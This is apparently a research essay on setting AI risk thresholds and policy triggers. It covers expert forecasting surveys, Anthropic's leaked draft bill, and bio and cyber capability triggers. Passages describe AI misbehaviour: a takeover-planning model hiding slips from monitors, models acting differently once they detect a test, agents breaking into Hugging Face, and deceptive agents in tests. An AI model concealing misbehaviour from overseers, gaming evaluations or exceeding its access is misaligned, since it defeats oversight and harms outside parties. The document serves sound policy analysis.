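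How well smaller harms from misuse predict catastrophes depends largely on what the attackers want. Criminals who extort small firms would often gladly extort large ones, so a rise in small ransomware attacks is a reasonable warning of bigger ones. Few of these criminals want to start a pandemic, so their crimes provide little evidence about the people who do.

Failed attempts by those people would be much more informative. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. It had used a harmless strain, and neighbours complained only about the smell. The cult then used the nerve agent sarin to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A count of deaths would have left out the anthrax attack, which was the earliest public sign of what the cult intended. AI companies should therefore look for users who try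 to get help with weapons, including those who fail.

### An AI system that waits

Catastrophes that an AI system causes deliberately are the hardest to predict from smaller harms. A system that planned to take control from humans might avoid lesser harms until it could succeed, since early misbehaviour could lead its developer to retrain it or shut it down. The absence of smaller harms would then be weak evidence that the system was safe.

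Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is planning a takeover, and that a model with no such plan has a 90% chance of getting through a year without a recorded incident. The table shows how such a year should change the 1% estimate, depending on how careful the planning model is. In the last two rows, the planning model has 60 opportunities to give itself away and does so on 5% of them.

| If the model is planning a takeover | Chance of a clean year | Chance that it is planning one, after a clean year |
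|---|---|---|
| It never slips | 100% | 1.1% |
| It slips, and monitors catch every slip | 5% | 0.05% |
| It slips, and monitors catch one slip in ten | 74% | 0.8% |

If a model planning a takeover would never slip, a year without detected incidents makes such a plan slightly more likely, because harmless models sometimes make mistakes. The same year lowers the risk of a takeover plan by a factor of about 20 if the planning model would sometimes slip and monitors are good.

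People who think small incidents are informative expect something like the second row. Models make mistakes and differ in their abilities and inclinations, so a clumsier one should reveal the danger before a more capable one succeeds. Anthropic argues that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and that at least one attempt would probably happen where a monitor could see it. The summer's incidents offer some support, because the agents' behavior was conspicuous. OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages, and Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that testers noticed the agents in AISI's July test behaving deceptively.

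But these are only the agents that people caught. Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal evidence in its four incidents, so those incidents are poor evidence about a model that would try. thezvi also doubts that a dangerous slip would stand out from the ordinary misbehaviour that companies see and tolerate.

Traces are also useful only if somebody reads them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, it was confident that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model had already attacked a real target during a test in January, but Anthropic didn't find out until August. METR's statement was correct because the attack happened before release, but nobody knew about the attack at the time. At that point, monitoring was closer to the third row of the table than the second.

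Researchers can test for misbehaviour before it arises on its own by putting a model in a situation where misbehaving seems advantageous. When Anthropic edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw to make the internet look more real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Newer models behaved better in the simulated copy of the incident, taking harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The test therefore can't show whether they would hold back in a real environment.

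## How much forecasts change with the threshold

Researchers can find out how much a severity threshold matters by asking the same people about several levels of harm. The survey by Saeri and colleagues is the largest to do this for AI. Smaller studies have covered outcomes from 50 deaths to human extinction.

### Five levels of harm

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 people from 37 countries who had worked on AI risk for at least two years or had made at least three substantial research contributions. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", according to how likely each was by September 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks ("business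 as usual") and once assuming that governments and companies make cost-effective efforts ("pragmatic mitigations"). The survey had three rounds in late 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

One expert, asked about discrimination by AI systems under business as usual, put 70 points on "substantial" harm, which starts at one casualty or $1 million, and the other 30 on "severe" harm, which starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million. As the threshold rises, this expert's probability of harm therefore falls from 100% for at least substantial harm to 30% for at least severe harm and zero for catastrophe.

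The averages across the panel are less extreme. Under business as usual, as mentioned earlier, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. An average severity score also limits what the rest of the distribution can look like, because it equals 1 plus the chances of reaching levels 2, 3, 4 and 5. For dangerous AI capabilities, the score is 3.49 and the chance of level 5 is 21.5%, so the chances of reaching levels 2, 3 and 4 must add up to 227.5%. The first two can't exceed 100% each, which leaves at least 27.5% for level 4. The same arithmetic gives limits for other risks:

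| Risk, business as usual | Substantial or worse | Severe or worse | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | At least 64% | 28% to 76% | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers | At least 66% | 32% to 77% | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | At least 66% | 31% to 77% | 12.8% |

Dangerous capabilities look much more worrying than false information when the threshold is catastrophic harm. Lowering the threshold to "severe" multiplies the chance that false information will pass it by at least 2.4, and the two risks could then be equally likely to pass.

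Pragmatic mitigations also changed the order of the risks. The experts thought these mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities to 12% and from competition between developers to 7%, but would not bring any of the 24 risks below 5%.

The separate figures aren't enough to calculate the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes happens, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring that this chance is high. If the catastrophes all tended to happen together, that chance could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely one. If they were independent, it would be at least 89%.

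### A million deaths or $100 billion

The University of Queensland (2026) announced the survey result as at least a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. An outcome could count as catastrophic by meeting just one criterion. According to MIT FutureTech, which published the survey's question wording, experts had to use the highest level that applied in any of ten categories of harm. A million deaths counted as catastrophic, but so did "multiple countries without power" or a total surveillance state.

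An expert could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die. The results suggest that many experts weren't thinking of deaths. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of being catastrophic, the same as weapons and cyberattacks. The survey described environmental harm mainly as AI's energy use, material use and carbon emissions, which seem unlikely to kill a million people by 2030.

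Before the survey began, Saeri and colleagues raised its financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. At the original threshold, an expert could have given those risks a probability close to 100%.

Even the higher threshold doesn't specify whether to add up losses over time. One expert wrote that global losses from scams were "well above the catastrophic $20B level", apparently after spreading $100 billion over five years. On that reading, ordinary fraud already counts as catastrophic. An expert who was thinking of a single $100 billion disaster would have given a much lower number.

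For a comparison based only on deaths, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) put the chance of a natural pandemic that kills more than a million people at 22% over about ten years, or roughly 12% over five. The group counted four such pandemics in the previous hundred years. If the survey's 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities were also only about deaths, AI would be almost twice as likely as a natural pandemic to kill a million people by 2030. That could be true, but the financial and political parts of the definition are a simpler explanation for the high figure.

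Saeri and colleagues compared their results with forecasting platforms and found that they agreed to within a factor of ten. But the question they cite was whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of losses. Its threshold for deaths was a thousand times lower than theirs, so the agreement is weaker support for their results than it seems.

### Catastrophe and extinction in the 2022 tournament

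The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a cleaner definition of catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, because it counted only deaths. Extinction was a separate question. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) made forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

The organisers' *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes, and *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives those for engineered pathogens (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation). For AI, You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives both groups' catastrophe figures and the superforecasters' extinction figure. Saeri and colleagues cite the roughly 3% for extinction.

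| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | About 2% | About 6 |
| Extinction from AI | About 3% | About 0.4% | About 8 |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% | About 4 |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |

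Raising the threshold from catastrophe to extinction cut the experts' estimate of AI risk by a factor of four and the superforecasters' by about five. The choice of forecasters mattered at least as much as the choice between the two thresholds. For engineered pathogens, the same change cut the experts' estimate by a factor of three and the superforecasters' by a factor of 80, so the two groups evidently disagreed widely about how likely a catastrophic epidemic would be to cause extinction.

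In all three pairs, the ratio between the groups' forecasts grew with the threshold. For AI, the gap shrank from about 10 percentage points to less than 3, but the ratio matters more for spending decisions. Someone whose estimate of extinction risk is 100 times another person's should be willing to pay up to 100 times as much for the same proportional cut in that risk.

The pattern is less consistent at lower thresholds. Biorisk experts expected more uses of biological weapons that kill at least 1,000 people by 2050 than superforecasters did, but fewer that kill at least 100,000. The experts also gave higher probabilities to the deaths of a tenth of humanity and to extinction. An assessor who knew only that the experts were "more worried" would therefore be wrong about the 100,000-death threshold.

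The tournament's forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The survey's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 to 2,000 times as high. The tournament's death threshold was about 800 times as high as the survey's, and a power law of the kind described earlier could account for the whole difference in forecasts if its exponent were between about 0.6 and 1.15, which is an ordinary range. But other differences probably matter too, because the survey also counted financial losses and damage to institutions, and it drew on different people.

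### Epidemics and smaller AI disasters

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put the risk at 0.3% a year, and said it would be 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

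At 1.5% a year, the chance over five years is about 7%. Saeri's panel gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of catastrophe over five years, even though its threshold for deaths was ten times higher. Cyberattacks and financial losses may explain much of the difference, because losses can reach $100 billion without an epidemic.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a newer study, asked one panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about both enormous disasters and much smaller ones. The panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The lower threshold was an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

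The higher threshold was the death of more than 10% of humanity in an AI-related catastrophe. The experts gave this a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. So their forecasts for the lower threshold were 12 to 62 times higher.

That change is surprisingly small, given that the death toll is about 16 million times lower. Suppose AI disasters followed a power law with an exponent of 0.5, at the pessimistic end of the values considered earlier. A 62% chance of at least one event with 50 deaths would then imply only about a 0.02% chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity. The experts' estimates are 40 to 200 times that. The experts seem to think the largest catastrophes would have different causes from smaller disasters such as a failed power grid. If they are right, even a perfect forecast of small disasters would leave most of the uncertainty about large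 ones unresolved.

Superforecasters gave the 50-death event a slightly higher chance than experts did, but in 2022 the experts' estimate for an AI catastrophe was about six times as high as the superforecasters'. This is consistent with disagreement shrinking as the threshold falls, though opinions may have changed in the four years between the forecasts. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* likewise reports significantly more agreement in the tournament about nearer-term AI outcomes than about AI risks.

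The institute found the same thing when it brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The concerned side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. For a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the figures were 40% and 30%. Some of that agreement must come from the longer period. Evidence from the next few years may do much less to bring the sides together, since even the answer to the most useful short-term question they found was expected to close only about 5% of the original gap.

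Surveys can still give different forecasts when the threshold is lower. The 2026 panel thought that if an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031, which implies a probability of about 16% by 2031 for the median expert. Saeri's experts gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to harm from dangerous capabilities alone, even though they were given an earlier deadline, a far higher threshold for deaths and the same financial threshold.

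One reason is that Saeri and colleagues report averages, while the institute reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the average is 10% but the median is 1%. Saeri's panel disagreed most about the most severe harms, where a few high answers can raise an average furthest. Its members also rated their own specialities and may have been unusually worried about them. A reader comparing the two headline percentages without these details would conclude that worse disasters are more likely than milder ones.

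### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan, who criticised the 2023 extinction statement, and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from orbits. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no past cases and no comparable theory, so they rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing this judgement as a number makes it seem more precise than it is. They also think a government that restricts people's freedom should give them reasons they can examine, which a forecaster's intuition doesn't provide.

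A good record on other questions is only limited evidence that a forecaster's estimates of rare disasters are accurate, because small probabilities are very hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance each, and none of them happens. That would occur 37% of the time if the forecaster was right, and 90% of the time if the true chance was only 0.1%. A hundred results therefore barely distinguish two estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Extinction forecasts are even harder to check, because there is only one case and nobody would be left to record it.

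Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, defends the numbers as a way to make disagreement visible. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that people who argue about AI policy already assume the risk is large or small but rarely say how large. He says of the experts and the superforecasters, "They might both be wrong, but we can at least start from here". This is a good reason to publish forecasts but a weaker reason to base a law on one.

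Another reply is that some decisions are the same across the whole range of forecasts. Posner values the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion. On that figure, a safeguard that would remove a hundredth of the AI extinction risk this century is worth about $24 billion at the superforecasters' 0.4% and $180 billion at the experts' 3%. Both groups should want the safeguard if it costs $10 billion. At $100 billion, the decision depends on which group the government believes, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies in full.

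The objection applies less to forecasts of mid-scale harm because people can check them against outcomes. The 2026 panel predicted the cybercrime losses Americans would report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the figures were $46 billion and $70 billion. The FBI will publish the totals, so forecasters who were badly wrong about 2026 will have several years to learn from their errors before 2031.

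Researchers can also score forecasts about the steps towards a disaster. The company Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology, and experts and superforecasters predicted the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of participants' forecasts of biological risk narrowed notably after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Because they saw both, it isn't clear how much of the narrowing came from the evidence and how much from wanting to agree.

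A forecast that can be scored can still be wrong. In the 2025 epidemic study, the median respondent thought language models wouldn't match the top virology team until after 2030, but when the researchers then ran the comparison, they found that models already had. That error directly affected the risk estimate, since the experts had said that such abilities would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Forecasting cybercrime accurately also wouldn't show that someone can forecast extinction, especially if the two have different causes.

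Researchers will be able to score the forecasts in Saeri's survey only partly. If its probabilities are right and nobody adds safeguards, the expected number of the 24 risks that cause catastrophic harm by September 2030 should be at least two, whether or not the risks are linked. But researchers would have to decide which losses AI caused and whether to add them up over five years. They would also need a rule for a loss of $50 billion, because "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion.

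## Where to set the trigger for action

Nobody will know before 2030 whether forecasts like these were right, so governments and companies have to decide in advance what finding would make them act. That finding can be less serious than the harm they want to prevent. The right trigger depends on the size of the harm and on how expensive or disruptive the response would be. A smoke alarm is meant to prevent deaths, but people accept that it also goes off when someone burns toast, because they only have to check the kitchen. If it also turned on sprinklers that soaked the house, they would want a much less sensitive alarm.

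### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use, but only in narrow cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the main conditions:

- The risk must be foreseeable and imminent.
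- It must involve more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage.
- It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that officials would also have to show that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe. The Commerce Department would take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how much a block would hurt the developer, its users and the public.

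Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft on social media, saying the threshold came directly from California law and did not reduce companies' liability. He also argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. That worry is reasonable, because an official who could block any model on suspicion could use the threat to punish a company for its politics. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's own experience of "a capricious executive branch".

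The appeal to California law is weaker than it sounds. In California, the figures help determine which risks a developer has to assess and write about, but the draft would also use them to determine when the government may stop a model. A threshold that is acceptable for requiring an assessment may be much too high for stopping a model.

The word "imminent" probably matters more than either figure. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had said the government should be able to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". A 5% chance of a disaster within the next year is significant, but few judges would call it imminent.

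A simple calculation shows why one standard of likelihood can't suit every harm. Suppose that blocking a model for three months costs its developer and users $1 billion, and that the block would certainly prevent the harm. Blocking is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above $1 billion divided by the size of the harm:

| Harm that blocking would prevent | Chance above which blocking is worthwhile |
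|---|---|
| $2 billion | 50% |
| $100 billion | 1% |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |

A judge could reasonably demand strong evidence before letting an official block a model over a possible loss of $2 billion, but that standard would be far too strict if the risk were a pandemic. The judge would still have to ask how believable the threat model was, because otherwise an official could justify almost any block by imagining a large enough disaster.

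### The objections and Anthropic's reply

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the judge would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model.

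The evidence for such an order might be poor as well. Evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would set standards for evaluators and license them. Hashim considers Anthropic's draft much weaker overall, though better on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

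Cimino compared the blocking procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, rejected the comparison in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He pointed out that workplace dangers are ordinary, whereas a mistake with advanced AI might be permanent. He added that under the workplace law, a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer first. He wants the government to block a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, with a quick way to challenge the decision in court. He thinks officials can already do this informally, and that they did so with Claude Fable 5 in a way that damaged relations with allies.

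The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, since both accept that the power is necessary and open to abuse. A law could use different triggers for short and long blocks. For example, a court might block a model for two weeks on limited evidence, but require much stronger evidence to extend the order. A mistaken two-week block would still do some harm, but much less than an indefinite one.

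Anthropic made some concessions within days. Cimino said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He agreed that the standard of proof for blocking a model must not be so strict that officials could never stop one in an emergency. He also thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds", but didn't suggest new figures.

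Even the original draft went further than Anthropic's 2024 position on California's SB 1047. *Re Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* quotes a letter in which the company favoured "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", which meant holding companies responsible for catastrophes after they happened. As described earlier, this deterrence is weakest against the largest harms.

### The Hugging Face attack under the draft

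TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that killing 49 people and causing $999 million of damage apparently "isn't really a problem". This is a little unfair, because the threshold would apply to harm that might happen, which nobody can predict that precisely, and a model that could kill 49 people could almost certainly kill 51.

It is harder to say whether the government could act after a small incident that might lead to a large one. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the harm was far below the draft's threshold. To block the model, the Commerce Department would have had to argue that the model was about to do something much worse. OpenAI could have replied that it had stopped the test. A judge would then have had trouble finding that the danger was imminent or that there was no alternative to blocking the model.

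Mowshowitz thinks incidents like this have strengthened the case for lower thresholds. Opponents used to warn about hypothetical cases that a low threshold might cover, and now there is a real one. But the attack supports giving regulators milder powers that they can use earlier more clearly than it supports blocking the model. A more secure test environment could have prevented the attack with much less burden than a block, so an order to repair the environment would have been more proportionate.

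Lower dollar thresholds alone wouldn't cover the many small cybercrimes that Anterola and colleagues count, because each causes harm far below even $10 million.

### Safeguards without a crossed threshold

AI companies' thresholds for biological weapons raise a similar problem. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds. Its higher threshold concerns help with new weapons for more capable attackers, such as a team with expert support.

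In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. That year, OpenAI also applied the safeguards for its "High" level in biology to GPT-5, though it "did not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. In 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached only the lower threshold, but it added protections against the dangers tied to both thresholds.

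These were sensible decisions, and they show that a high threshold doesn't stop a careful company from acting early. But the written threshold didn't make the companies act. Another company could also conclude that the threshold was not crossed, add no protections, and still be following its policy.

A company can also reinterpret a threshold after it sees the results. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded that "many models already" gave significant help with new weapons if one read the higher threshold literally. Anthropic said this reading didn't match the risks it cared about and it would probably revise the wording. It may have been right about the risks, but a threshold is a weak commitment if the company that wrote it can reinterpret it.

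### The uneven burden of evidence

Critics argue that it is much easier to support the conclusion that a model hasn't crossed these thresholds than the conclusion that it has. A threshold that describes a finished weapon covers many steps. An assessor needs evidence about nearly every step to conclude that a model has crossed it, but can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to one step that the model can't help with or that nobody has tested.

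Suppose an attack has six steps, and an assessor is 90% sure for each step that the model can provide enough help. If the six judgements are independent, the assessor can be only 53% sure that the model can provide enough help with all six. At 80% for each step, the figure falls to 26%. An assessor can therefore have good evidence about every step and still report that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold.

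It would be unethical to test whether a model can help someone build and release a real weapon, so companies use indirect evidence from knowledge tests and laboratory trials. Someone can always call this evidence suggestive but insufficient, so even assessments made in good faith can lean towards concluding that the threshold hasn't been crossed.

The asymmetry is partly justified. If an attack requires six steps and the model can't help with one that attackers can't manage alone, the model won't enable the attack, however good it is at the other five. Anterola and colleagues make this point about the physical steps, where hands-on skill matters more than information. But it is a mistake to treat an untested step as one the model has failed. Anterola and colleagues also warn that laboratory automation and specialised design tools are weakening the physical barriers, so a step that stops attackers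 this year may not stop them next year.

The effect of a threshold depends heavily on whether a company requires proof of safety or proof of danger. Anthropic's policy in April 2026 asked developers for "a compelling argument" that a model did not significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm. Under that rule, a gap in the evidence is a reason for more safeguards, as it was with Opus 4. A company could therefore correct much of the imbalance without changing the threshold if it always required proof of safety. However, this would restrict some harmless models, because proof of safety is also hard to get.

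### Warning levels at the bottlenecks

Another remedy is to keep the final threshold and add warning levels before it. Each would be based on a measurement at a step where attackers usually fail. In a laboratory trial, for example, a company could record how long participants take to finish a task with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct them. It would commit in advance to what result would require more safeguards. Partial evidence would then count in favour of adding them, and a company that didn't want to would have to explain why.

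Leading models already score far above experts on one virology test, so a warning based on that test would always be on. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat such scores as a precondition, not a trigger.

One proposal bases the trigger on the physical and hands-on steps. Experts would give a range for how much a model helps at each step. A computer would draw values from those ranges many times and calculate how much the model multiplies an attacker's chance of success. The trigger could be a doubling at the 90th percentile, which would be met if about a tenth of the simulations showed at least a doubling. This rule is cautious because it could be met even if the central estimate were well below a doubling.

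Nobody can use the proposal yet, because the estimates for those steps don't exist. It also concerns attacks on the scale of a pandemic, so a model might help someone kill 60 people, which counts as catastrophic under California law, without coming near this trigger. But unlike a threshold that describes only the finished weapon, the proposal identifies what researchers should measure next.

### Graduated triggers for cyberattacks

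Triggers are easier to set for cyberattacks because researchers can safely run a whole attack against a simulated target. Anterola and colleagues propose a series of triggers. The first, described earlier, is a model completing all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, even once. Later triggers would cover models that find unknown software flaws by themselves and models that break into well-defended systems from start to finish.

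The results so far show how quickly models approached the first trigger. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), except those used for GPT-4o's average, which had 10 million.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
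| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

An earlier warning level at 16 steps, halfway through the attack, would have alerted Anthropic in February, two months before its next model completed the whole attack. It would not have helped OpenAI, whose models went from about 11 steps to 22 and passed both points at once. When models improve this fast, companies may get no advance notice from a warning level unless they also test during training.

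When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, it classified the model as "High" for cyber risk, introduced safeguards and offered some abilities only through a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, also released in April, did better on the same test but triggered no formal requirement, because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. If both companies had adopted the first trigger, both would have had to add safeguards.

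Anterola and colleagues try to keep one lucky run from setting off the trigger, but their safeguard has no effect. They require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, and with the kind of interval they chose, a single success meets that requirement.

Missed dangers are a bigger concern. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. With 60 attempts, the chance of failing all of them falls to about 5%. If a company instead had to show that the success rate was below 5%, using the same kind of interval at 95% confidence, it would need 72 failures in a row. The biological case has the same problem, but here a company can solve it by paying for more attempts.

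The later triggers are less developed. Anterola and colleagues think the second has already been met for open-source software, because one group of AI agents found 203 previously unknown flaws in it. They don't give an equally clear test for the third.

One proposed trigger for automated AI research is that a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times its previous rate for at least three months. Because this trigger doesn't mention harm, it avoids having to guess how faster research might lead to a catastrophe. But by the time anyone could confirm it, the field would have made at least 15 months of progress at the previous rate, so the trigger would work better alongside an earlier warning level.

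### Risk tiers and incident reports

Risk tiers apply the same idea to whole systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, recommends stricter standards for each higher tier, partly so that governments don't burden low-risk systems. A low-tier system might need only a published test report, while a top-tier one might need a licence. AIGI wants companies to make their tiers more standardised, because their different methods make it hard to compare safeguards or see how much each developer adds to overall risk.

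Standard tiers still need boundaries, and the evidence for setting them varies by type of risk. OECD.AI's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: insights from the AI Action Summit* reports that participants in discussions around the summit warned against applying one standard to every kind of risk. Cybercrime, for example, is well established, while risks from autonomous AI are newer. If every tier required the same strength of evidence, a model could end up in a high tier for cybercrime and a low one for loss of control only because researchers have better data on cybercrime.

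A reporting rule can have a much lower trigger than any of these, because a report doesn't stop anyone from using a model. The events of summer 2026 are good evidence for such a rule. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to find the break-ins in its own tests. None of those break-ins would have justified blocking a model under Anthropic's draft, and no trigger for blocking could have worked while nobody knew about them.

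California's reporting rule might still be too narrow, because it covers a loss of control that injures someone, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. Lawmakers could add any case where an AI agent enters an outsider's computer systems without permission. Anthropic's draft would require evaluators to alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators could just as easily report less urgent problems, which would give officials time to investigate before officials needed a judge.

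### The costs of acting early

Low triggers produce false alarms, especially when real dangers are rare. Suppose companies release 100 models a year and two are dangerous. A test that catches 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones will flag about 12 models, of which only two are likely to be dangerous. Ten false alarms may be acceptable if each flagged model is only examined more closely, but if flagged models are banned, the public loses ten useful ones.

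Reporting has drawbacks too. When New York was considering the RAISE Act, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained that its definition of a safety incident was too broad and its 72-hour reporting deadline too short. He thought companies would report too much and lose sight of the real problems, and that large fines for technical mistakes could endanger smaller firms. A regulator that received thousands of trivial reports might also miss an important one. Requiring short initial reports, with full investigations only for serious cases, would reduce the reporting burden, and basing penalties on company size would reduce the risk to smaller firms.

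Any trigger also gives a company a reason to stay just below it. In the Anthropic trials described earlier, the 1.97-fold improvement with Opus 4.5 fell just short of 2, the level the company had set beforehand as its signal for concern. There is no sign that Anthropic aimed for this result. The trial was small, and a difference of 0.03 could easily be chance. But a less careful company could run fewer attempts, give its model a smaller computing budget or stop testing once it got a convenient answer.

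Fixing the number of attempts and the budget in advance would help prevent cheating. Basing the trigger on the upper end of the estimated range would also help, since a company with an uncertain result would then need a larger trial to avoid the safeguards. Introducing restrictions in several small steps also weakens the incentive to cheat. A company gains a great deal by lowering its score from 2 to 1.97 if that removes a full set of restrictions, but very little if restrictions start at 1.5 and increase gradually.
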